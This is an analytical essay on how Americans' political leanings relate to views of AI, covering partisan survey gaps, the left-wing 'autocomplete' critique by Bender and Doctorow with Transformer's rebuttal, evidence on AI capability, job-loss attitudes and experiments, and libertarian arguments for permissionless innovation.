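The difference in AI use between Republicans and Democrats is small, and surveys disagree on whether it exists. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 36% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats used AI tools at least weekly. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) put the shares at 43% and 39% in April. Pew and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which recruit their panels by random sampling instead of accepting volunteers, found about equal use in both parties. Annenberg found that 34% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats were frequent users in June and July, when YouGov was also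 polling. At work, however, Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats used AI in 16% more activities than Republicans did.

Even the party gap in frequent AI use in YouGov's own data would explain little of the party gap in capability judgments. Suppose frequent users are 30 points more likely than everyone else to say AI outperforms people. If Republicans are 4 points more likely to be frequent users, that adds about 1.2 points (4 × 0.3) to the gap in judgments. The 8-point gap in frequent use from August 2025 would add 2.4 points.

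Annenberg's summer survey allows a similar calculation for a different belief. In it, 29% of heavy users and 9% of non-users expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over ten years, a gap of 20 points. The parties' rates of heavy use differed by only one point, so use accounts for about 0.2 of the 7 points between Republicans (22%) and Democrats (15%) on this question.

People's views of what AI can do can also affect how much they use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that most people who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as one reason. Some light users in the July poll may have rated AI poorly because it had disappointed them, while others may have avoided it because they already expected little from it.

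### Experiments on accepting AI's recommendations

Conservatives may also accept AI's suggestions more readily than liberals for reasons that have little to do with how capable they think it is. In *Swipe right* (*Journal of Consumer Psychology*, 2026; first published online in May 2025), Paul, Mohanty and colleagues reported six studies with 1,548 participants and a separate test using a Facebook advertisement. Participants placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative and responded to AI-generated recommendations for films, music or recipes. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept them.

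The researchers' explanation is that conservatives tend to resist change and so prefer consistency in what they watch, hear and eat. People of all political leanings believe that AI recommendations mostly reflect their past choices, and conservatives like that familiarity more than liberals do.

To test this, the researchers varied how they described the recommendation. Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*, reported that the gap disappeared when the suggestion departed from a person's usual tastes or came from an unfamiliar service. Paul and colleagues more cautiously describe the effect as weaker when people realise that the AI does not know their past preferences. In another study, participants chose between a music app that relied on their listening history and one that offered surprises. Conservatives leaned towards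 the first, while liberals were more evenly split.

Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, these experiments are good evidence that the link to past choices matters. They are weaker evidence about conservatism itself, which is correlated with age, religion and many other things. In the Facebook test, advertisements for an AI-generated playlist got more clicks in conservative-leaning regions, but the people who clicked may not have been conservatives.

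The stakes were also low. A preference for familiar music may help explain why people follow a streaming service's suggestions, but it does not explain why Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say AI thinks better than a quiz champion.

Experiments in other settings have found different patterns. Cui and van Esch's *Autonomy and control* reports four studies of shops where AI registers what customers take, so they can leave without scanning anything. Among people for whom political identity was prominent, liberals preferred these shops to ones with self-service kiosks, while conservatives were indifferent. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Research Finds Political Beliefs Shape Trust in Smart Technologies* describes research in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to share their data with products such as voice assistants and home security systems.

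Fact-checking is closer to a test of whether people trust AI's judgment. In a two-country experiment reported by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), participants rated how believable social media posts were after seeing a fact-check from either an AI or a person. The AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than the human ones, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. If conservatives generally had more faith in AI's abilities, they should have responded to it more strongly than progressives did. However, the posts came from the news of 2020 and 2022, so the experiment may reflect opinion from before the parties switched positions on AI.

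## The left-wing case that AI is only autocomplete

Polls show that Democrats rate AI's abilities slightly lower than Republicans do. Some left-wing writers go much further and argue that chatbots cannot think or understand, because they only guess the next word, like the autocomplete on a phone. The best-known sources of this view are an academic paper from 2021, a popular book from 2025 and a speech by a science fiction writer. Together they make three claims, about language, investors and employers, and each could be true without the others.

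### Form and meaning

The claim about language comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that such a program cannot learn what words mean, however much text it processes. Text gives it only form, their term for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as the pairing of expressions with the intents that speakers can use them to convey, so understanding an expression requires working out the intent. They argued that a program that receives only expressions has nothing from which to learn this pairing.

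They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what a coconut is. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

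Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the argument to larger models. Much of their paper concerns other problems, such as the energy that training uses and the racist and sexist views in text from the internet. The parrot appears where they explain why people find sense in a model's output. Readers interpret a text by imagining who wrote it and what that person wanted, and they do this out of habit even when nobody wrote it. The model, they argued, only strings together word sequences according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

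Bender and Koller also cite experimental evidence from Niven and Kao. Google's model BERT had scored well on a test of whether it could follow arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added items that negated part of each original. It had been relying on words that hinted at the right answer.

The argument implies less about ability than its popular versions suggest. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. If these ever matched the best translation programs, they wrote, it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who accepts their definition of understanding can therefore expect a program to translate as well as a professional while understanding nothing. The claim that a program does not understand is thus closer to a claim about minds than to one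 about capabilities. Bender and Koller did make one prediction about ability, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

### Who gains from the hype

The claim about investors is central to *The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. They call AI a con and "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. The term covers software that decides who gets a loan, sorts photographs, recommends films, transcribes speech and generates text, and they argue that the shared label makes each product look cleverer than it is. They report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their total investment that quarter.

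Bender and Hanna think warnings that AI might kill everyone also help sellers, by making the product look powerful and drawing attention away from harm to real people. In one of their examples of such harm, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020 because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. They do approve of some tools, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which part of a scan needs the closest look.

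Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, argues that technology companies need hype to support their share prices. He made the argument in a December 2025 speech at the University of Washington, published on his website, Pluralistic, as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*. Investors pay more for a company's earnings if they expect it to grow. By his figures, they value each dollar Amazon earns at $36 and each dollar the retailer Target earns at $10. A company that already has 90% of its market has little room left to grow, and its shares can collapse when investors notice. Facebook lost about $240 billion in value in one day in 2022 after reporting slightly slower growth than it had forecast. Doctorow concludes that such companies have to keep finding new growth stories, and that AI follows online video, cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

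This gives executives a motive to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence that the product doesn't work. In Doctorow's own example, the telecoms company Worldcom defrauded investors over orders for fibre-optic cable and its chief executive went to prison, yet some of that cable now carries Doctorow's home internet connection.

### The reverse centaur

Doctorow's claim about employers starts from the automation theory term "centaur", which means a person whom a machine assists, such as a driver in a car. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine. His example is an Amazon delivery driver, whose van has cameras that track the driver's eyes and mouth and take off points for looking the wrong way or singing.

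Doctorow then imagines a hospital buying AI for its radiologists. They could use the software as a second opinion, looking again whenever it disagreed with them. They would read perhaps 98 X-rays a day instead of 100 but miss fewer tumours. Doctorow, who has cancer, says he would be delighted. But he thinks investors are betting that the hospital will instead fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, save $20 million a year and give half of that to the AI company. The few who remained would have to check the machine's diagnoses too fast to stay alert, and would take the blame for what it missed.

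Doctorow's argument in the speech depends partly on the autocomplete claim. He calls AI "just a word guessing program" and says this makes its mistakes hard to spot. For example, if most code libraries have names that follow a pattern but one doesn't, a model will predict a name for the exception that fits the pattern, and criminals can publish malicious code under that name.

The complaint about employers doesn't depend on the claim that AI only guesses words. Cory Doctorow says that if AI could do people's jobs, this "would still be a problem", because society would have to decide what to do with everyone who lost theirs. In an interview introduced in Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he says that what a machine does matters much less than whom it does it for and to. A radiologist replaced by a machine loses her salary whether or not the machine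 is good at her job, and either way her employer made the decision. Doctorow's main remedy, sectoral bargaining, would strengthen her position in both cases. It lets workers across an industry negotiate with all its employers at once, but American law has barred most workers from it since the late 1940s.

If AI turns out to be good at the work, the complaint loses allies. Doctorow acknowledges that patients may well side with the machine if they hear that radiology could become almost free once 32,000 radiologists find other jobs. He therefore tells critics to stress that AI's work will be worse, so that patients and radiologists want the same thing. If the machine reads scans better than people do, patients' and radiologists' interests diverge, and radiologists have to argue about how to share the gains.

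### The reply from Transformer

*The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, responds at length to the autocomplete view. It quotes versions of the view from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and the literary magazine *n+1*, and traces them to Bender's work.

The essay's first objection is that "predicts the next word" describes a task but gives little information about what a program must learn to do it well. For example, the most reliable way to predict the number at the end of a worked sum is to do the sum. Transformer argues that training on an enormous number of such cases probably forces a model to build internal representations of the world. The essay compares the autocomplete view to the argument that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is correct, but it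 does not measure how strongly the gas absorbs infrared radiation.

Bender and Koller had anticipated the idea that a model might learn meaning from enough text. They answered that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That assumes the octopus memorises replies and cannot work out general rules, which is the point in dispute. They accepted that models' internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar.

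Transformer's second objection is that training has changed. Early models learned only to continue text from the internet. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer, and train models to work through problems step by step. Chatbots still produce answers piece by piece, but they are no longer trained only to imitate existing text.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They wrote that it does not apply to systems that also learn from reading-comprehension exercises. They also agreed that a model could in principle learn what computer code means from unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, if its developers equipped it to interpret them. The human ratings and answers marked right or wrong that are used to train current chatbots arguably provide a similar signal.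 If so, the argument does not rule out that these chatbots have learned some meaning.

Bender has not softened her position. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she listed the "computational metaphor" among the ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people. In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues also argued that steering a model's output is different from giving it an intention. They wrote that one test is whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Better training does not answer this argument, because a very capable system could still fail that test.

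The essay's third objection, a political one, is that if AI is fake, nobody needs to regulate it or prepare for it, and critics only have to wait for the bubble to burst. This is partly unfair. Doctorow wants to burst the bubble as fast as possible, restore sectoral bargaining and keep AI-generated work out of copyright, so that studios have to pay people if they want to own what they publish. Bender and Hanna want policies that limit how others use automation.

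Dismissing AI's abilities weakens the case for some rules, such as safety tests for powerful models. Doctorow calls AI safety "nonsense" and says AI bosses love the people who worry about it, because a machine that could end the world must be worth a lot of money. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a 2026 review by a longtime fan who had just taken a course on AI strategy, disputes his cynicism about the safety movement and argues that his analysis of work belongs in it.

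### Why the critics were suspicious

Cryptocurrency is probably the critics' best answer. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who founded the People's Policy Project, does not share the autocomplete view, but he told Transformer that the industry has a credibility problem. For about a decade before chatbots, he said, it seemed fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which "do appear to be completely useless" for production. Doctorow says he spent two years explaining why he thought crypto was stupid, and its enthusiasts told him first that he did not understand it and then that someone was paying him. People who had ignored the industry's promises about crypto had good reason to doubt what it said about chatbots in 2023.

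That is a reason to distrust salespeople, though, and it matters less once people can try the product. Transformer points out that crypto never attracted nearly as much interest as AI from people who were not promoting it.

Executives' own statements also invite doubt. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that newcomers hear chief executives say their technology might destroy the world and then watch them build it. He said the newcomers conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

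Companies have also oversold their products. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model that it said could summarise papers and solve maths problems. According to Bender and Hanna, the demonstration stayed online for three days, while scientists shared examples of its fake citations. Apparently automatic products may also rely on hidden human workers. *Beyond the Hype*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of Bender and Hanna's book, describes people remotely driving vehicles that companies advertise as fully automated. These cases, like BERT's test score, are good reasons to ask whether a result could come from memorised text, superficial cues or human help.

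### The forecast that progress would stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it underwhelming. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, likened the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to the step from one iPhone to the next. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, explained that AI companies had been getting diminishing returns from pretraining models on ever more text and had turned to post-training, which refines an existing model. That autumn, *n+1* went further and forecast that the pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall" (quoted in Transformer).

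The evidence available at the time did not clearly support this. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites estimates by METR, a research organisation, of how long people need for the programming tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The second increase was smaller than the first, about 27-fold against 33-fold, but it took 29 months instead of 34. The estimate therefore doubled every 6.1 months after GPT-4, compared with every 6.7 months before it.

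Results from 2026 show that the forecast was wrong. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that human experts have read and understood it. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month. Superficial cues cannot explain a proof that passes Lean, because Lean checks every logical step regardless of how convincing the text sounds.

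Forecasting offers another check, since nobody can memorise the outcome of an event that has not happened. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

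The Remote Labor Index is the closest test of AI on paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

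Even the best agent fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Doctorow's claim that AI can't do your job was right about almost all of these projects when he made it, and is still right about most. But the share of projects that the best agent completed successfully rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so it would be risky for a union to plan on the claim staying true.

Doctorow also predicted that the bubble would burst but gave no date, and it had not burst by early December 2026. A crash would not show that the technology was useless, and Doctorow himself expects useful open-source models to survive one.

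### Left-wing figures who take AI's abilities seriously

Senator Bernie Sanders, perhaps the best-known figure on the American left, treats AI as a powerful technology. According to Transformer, he wrote in *The Guardian* that AI is "getting far too little discussion in Congress" given its importance and the speed of its progress. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, made regulating AI a major part of his platform when he ran for Congress.

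Bruenig worries that the left will avoid AI tools in campaigns and policy work while the right uses them. Transformer cites American Association of Political Consultants figures showing that 44% of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. Pew found almost no party gap in chatbot use among the general public, so the difference seems specific to the profession.

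The British left-wing journalist Aaron Bastani argued in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that technology could eventually end scarcity and free people from most work. He had earlier called for a working week of 10 or 12 hours. In his view, the more work machines can do, the stronger the case for sharing what they produce. *Transformer* places him in a left-wing tradition of belief in industrial power that goes back to Marx.

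### Writers, newspapers and voters

Essays by intellectuals are not evidence of what left-wing voters believe. Transformer chose its quotations to illustrate an argument. It also cites a social media post calling ChatGPT autocomplete that got more than 70,000 likes, which shows that the idea is popular with some users of one site. Bores told Transformer that constituents who approach him worry about what AI can do rather than dismiss it, but people who seek out a politician are not a representative sample either. Polls are better evidence, and YouGov found only small gaps between the parties' ratings of AI, which does not suggest that most Democrats regard it as a fake.

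A study of newspapers from before ChatGPT shows that a political side's press can differ from its voters. *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023) describes research by Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere on 7,840 American and British articles that mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" between May 2019 and May 2021. Software counted the positive and negative emotional words in each article. Liberal-leaning outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* were more negative than conservative-leaning ones such as *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Mail*.

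The researchers attributed the difference to concern that AI would magnify social biases such as racism. Coverage became more negative after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which drew attention to those biases. Neither concern about unemployment nor concern about privacy explained the difference.

The software measured the tone of the writing, so the study does not show how powerful AI seemed to journalists. An article about a biased hiring program will contain many negative words even if its author thinks AI is very powerful. The tone of the press also did not match partisan opinion. In 2021 Republicans were still more worried about AI than Democrats, although conservative outlets wrote about it more warmly.

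## Who expects workers to lose: surveys and experiments on jobs

Doctorow complains that employers will use AI to cut jobs and share the savings with the companies that sell it. Many people outside the left expect at least the job cuts. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten US adults thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6% thought it would increase them, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Democrats and Democratic leaners make up a little under half of the country. Even if they all expected job losses, about six in ten of the remaining adults would have to expect them too to reach that total.

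People who agree that AI will eliminate jobs can still disagree about who will benefit and whether governments should slow the change or help workers adapt.

### Four theories about who wins

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues studied these disagreements in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2024). In November 2023, YouGov asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, wages and hiring, and whether it would add to workers' skills or replace them. The researchers then sorted respondents using latent class analysis, which looks for hidden groups whose members tend to give the same combinations of answers.

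For example, suppose a population contains two equal groups. In one, 80% expect AI to raise wages and 80% expect it to raise hiring. In the other, 20% expect each. Across the whole population, half expect higher wages and half expect more hiring, so if the two answers were unrelated, a quarter would expect both. But 34% do (half of 0.8 × 0.8, plus half of 0.2 × 0.2). The researcher sees only the answers, so a computer searches for the group sizes and answer rates that best explain surpluses like this one, then estimates each person's chance of belonging to each group. Someone who expected both would have a 94% chance of belonging to the first group. Real studies need more than two questions to identify the groups.

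Researchers choose the number of groups and their names. The method produces groups even when people's views vary continuously from hope to fear, so the boundaries between groups may be less sharp than their names make them seem.

Borwein and colleagues divide people into four groups. Substituters expect AI to replace workers, lower wages and widen inequality. Complementers expect it to make workers more skilled and the economy larger. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reports only slightly fewer Complementers than Substituters. Uncertains do not know what to expect. Descriptions of the fourth group, Skeptics, differ. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) calls them highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, while the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as people without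 decisive views, which makes them sound much like the Uncertains.

Substituters were more likely to favour policies that delay job loss, such as taxes on automation and strict regulation of AI, and also favoured limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining or wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. In the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. The researchers report less about the politics of the other two groups.

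That party pattern fits 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party, though it looks odd beside the left-wing critique of AI. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports an experiment with the same respondents that compared reactions to AI and globalisation. People were generally warmer towards AI, but their support fell when it came with job losses. Democrats tended to remain optimistic even then, while Republicans became more sceptical. Several later surveys have found Democrats more worried about their work than Republicans, so the link between party and belief has probably weakened since 2023 and may have reversed.

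The groups also disagreed less over policy than their names suggest. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that supporters of every party ranked retraining first among possible responses, more regulation second and a larger safety net third. Substituters can favor an automation tax more than Complementers do and still prefer retraining.

Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, notes that the study covers only one point in time. Magistro's follow-up will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, which should show whether Substituters have changed parties or Democrats have become Substituters. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how the two groups expected AI to affect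 firms, consumers and workers.

### What using ChatGPT did to opinions in Britain

Surveys like this one cannot show whether contact with AI changes people's politics. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age UK adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Most were novices; 23% had never used their account, and only 30% used it at least weekly. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly assigned 504 of them to use ChatGPT for these tasks and the other 537 to work without it.

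People who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more likely to expect to lose their own job to a machine or to someone better with technology, but they wanted more from the welfare state. Their support for government training schemes rose clearly, while their support for guaranteed jobs and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed rose by amounts near the threshold of statistical significance. They also placed themselves further left on a 0-to-10 political scale.

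Using ChatGPT raised participants' support for welfare without raising their sense of personal risk. This doesn't fit the common view among political scientists that support for welfare is a kind of insurance, in which people who fear losing their jobs to a new technology want benefits in case they do. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that participants were thinking of other people. Having found the tool useful, they felt safe themselves but could see that less fortunate workers might lose out. Researchers call concern for society "sociotropic" and concern for oneself "egotropic".

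The evidence for the sociotropic half of this conclusion is indirect, because none of the fixed-answer questions asked what would happen to other people's jobs. Someone who has just watched AI speed up their work might instead conclude that the country can afford a more generous welfare state, without worrying about anybody in particular. That would fit the participants' warmer view of AI. The researchers had also preregistered the insurance account as their prediction, but not the sociotropic one.

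The averages hid opposite changes among women and men. The share of women who feared losing their job to someone better with technology was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it, while the share of men was 8% without and 10% with. Support for the unemployed fell by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among women and rose by about 0.3 among men. This pattern is consistent with self-interest, but the increase in fear among men is too small to explain their increase in support on its own. If the extra 2% of men who became fearful had produced the whole rise, each of them would have had to move 15 points on a scale where the largest possible move is 4. Smaller changes in worry could have contributed, since the researchers counted only people who thought job loss likely.

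Question order may partly explain the shift in left–right position. Participants placed themselves on the scale after answering the welfare questions, and some may have wanted to be consistent. Still, the change was greatest among people without a degree, whom the left often struggles to reach. In the group without ChatGPT, they stood to the right of graduates and were less supportive of all three welfare measures. Among participants who used ChatGPT, graduates and non-graduates did not differ significantly.

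Nobody knows how long these effects last. Americans' concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, even as chatbots have spread. If using a chatbot made people lastingly more positive about AI, concern should have fallen, unless other developments pushed it up.

### Watching a model do one's own work

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig tried a more threatening kind of exposure in *What If You See It?* (2025), an unpublished manuscript. They showed workers videos of language models doing the core task that people in their occupation do most often. According to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the videos shifted support for a tax on automation and for regulation of AI, but not for traditional redistribution.

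| | Used ChatGPT for work tasks (UK, 2023) | Watched a model do their own main task |
|---|---|---|
| Support for limits on AI | Fell | Rose |
| Support for social spending | Rose, mainly for training | No change |

One explanation is that people fear less for themselves when AI helps them than when it replaces them. ChatGPT helped the British participants, while the people watching videos saw a model work in their place. The two studies also differed in their participants and in the policies they asked about, so the comparison cannot prove this. An earlier Spanish experiment gives the explanation some support. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Gallego and others found that information about technological risk made people keener to slow technological change but no keener on compensation.

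Other warnings have had less effect. National Affairs' *Real Work* summarises an experiment in which researchers told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause severe job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the warnings made people more worried about unemployment but did not increase support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. A nearer date generally made no difference.

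Threatened workers may prefer taxes and rules because these could save their jobs, whereas benefits only replace their wages. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India to find out what people value in their work. Pay and benefits mattered most to 26%, while the others mainly valued a sense of purpose (33%), the company of other people (23%) or recognition (17%). These shares hardly varied with income or between office and manual workers.

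Many people want to protect the work itself, but most said they would leave their job for enough money. Only a fifth said they would stay if someone offered them up to 120% of their salary to leave. People who thought AI likely to automate their job asked for slightly less money than others did.

Jacobs also found that people who worked mainly for the pay were furthest to the left on redistribution. But people who valued work for other reasons showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is rigged when they expected AI to damage jobs in their industry. That could help explain why job losses from earlier automation often helped right-wing populists, even where governments paid generous benefits. These are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and DeepMind supported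 the survey.

### One's own job and the country's

People consistently see automation as a greater threat to the country's jobs than to their own. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. In an earlier American experiment by Ladreit, information about automation made people more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own occupation.

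The party gap depends on which of these a pollster asks about, and on the wording.

| Belief | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Own job is likely to go within five years because of technology or AI (data to 2025) | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| AI will harm their career opportunities and wages (2026) | 40% | 32% |
| Worried about AI job loss in their household (2026) | 61% | 47% |

The first row comes from Bloom and Makridis, the second from Axios and the third from Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, which cites polling that Reuters reported in June. The gaps grow from 1 point to 8 to 14, but the questions also become easier to say yes to, so the rows don't show a trend. Only Bloom and Makridis asked the same question repeatedly, and the gap they found reached 4.2 points in early 2026. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to worry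 about AI and work, but only slightly more likely to expect to be laid off.

### Unions

News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) reports that unions have responded to these worries by demanding a greater say over how companies deploy AI. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) spent six months on interviews and similar research in health care, media, entertainment and education. It found that workers in all four sectors were already shaping the use of AI, partly through union negotiations. But some of the people most directly affected were less likely to receive training or have any influence over decisions. This kind of research can show what unions are doing, but not how many members agree or whether Republican and Democratic members want different things.

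A say over AI is an easier demand to agree on than a ban. A Complementer who likes the technology may still want a say in how her hospital uses it. The harder problem for unions is that they represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce that AI now threatens, and those workers may not be natural allies. In Western Europe, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and left-wing parties, and more supportive of the mainstream right. In the United States, by contrast, Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats worked in slightly more exposed occupations, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites research in which counties with more job advertisements for AI skills tended to vote more Democratic.

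### How much of the labour critique crosses party lines

Many people in both parties distrust employers and expect AI to eliminate jobs. Only 27% of Americans in the Bentley–Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Support for retraining and regulation is also broad. Doctorow hoped to unite workers with the people they serve by arguing that AI will do worse work, and many voters had already connected the harms to both groups. Borwein and colleagues found that people who saw AI as a threat expected it to harm consumers as well as replace workers. In 2023, however, the people most likely to hold this view leaned Republican.

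Larger social insurance is more of a left-wing preference. Complementers, who lean liberal, were more likely to favour it, and people did not become more supportive of redistribution after watching AI do their own job. But the British experiment shows that people without degrees can move towards the left's position on welfare after using the technology. Support for sectoral bargaining, Doctorow's main remedy, is harder to judge because it was not among the nine policies that Battiston and colleagues offered people, which included a robot tax and the break-up of large technology companies.

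The claim that chatbots only predict words is the least widely believed. Battiston and colleagues offered people in the United States, Germany and Italy a cash prize for correctly choosing whether language models work by prediction, by fixed rules, or as an intelligence that copies the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. A jobs campaign that opens by calling AI autocomplete is therefore using a description most voters don't recognise.

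Fear for jobs can also lead people to support policies that the left opposes. Substituters wanted limits on immigration as well as taxes on automation. In Quebec, the nationalist Parti Québécois has proposed using automation and robots in place of immigrant workers. Magistro and colleagues warn that Republicans could adopt the same idea and present AI as a way to protect native-born workers from foreign competition.

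## Libertarian optimism about AI

Libertarians argue that AI will not leave workers with nothing to do, because people always want more than they have. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He also called AI a "universal problem solver", wrote that slowing it down "will cost lives", and endorsed accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development.

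Andreessen denied that techno-optimism was a political philosophy. The journalist David Meyer disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described Andreessen's dislike of regulation as "libertarian-ish", which seems right. He wants markets free of the state, but he also wants a strong American military and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system for the vulnerable.

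Adam Thierer has made the case in more detail. He is a technology policy researcher at the free-market R Street Institute and used to work at the libertarian Cato Institute. His central idea is "permissionless innovation", meaning that inventors should not need anyone's approval before they create something. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. Under that principle, regulators keep a new technology off the market until they are satisfied it is safe.

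Andreessen and Thierer mainly argue that regulators know too little to judge new technology, that rules protect established companies, that state control is itself a danger, and that growth is worth more than avoiding speculative harms.

### What regulators can know

Andreessen takes his point about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that information about what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that prices convey it better than any planner could collect it. Thierer adds that people learn about a new technology by trying it and making mistakes, and that a company loses the chance to learn this way if it has to prove its product harmless before selling it. Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) cites J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation prevented this kind of learning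 in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States.

However, Hayek's argument is about knowledge that somebody already has. A baker knows what flour costs and which loaves sell. When a company releases a new AI model, neither the company nor its customers may know what a criminal could do with it. If the victims are neither buyers nor sellers, the price will not reflect the harm to them. Regulators' ignorance is therefore not enough to show that market prices contain better information about the risks.

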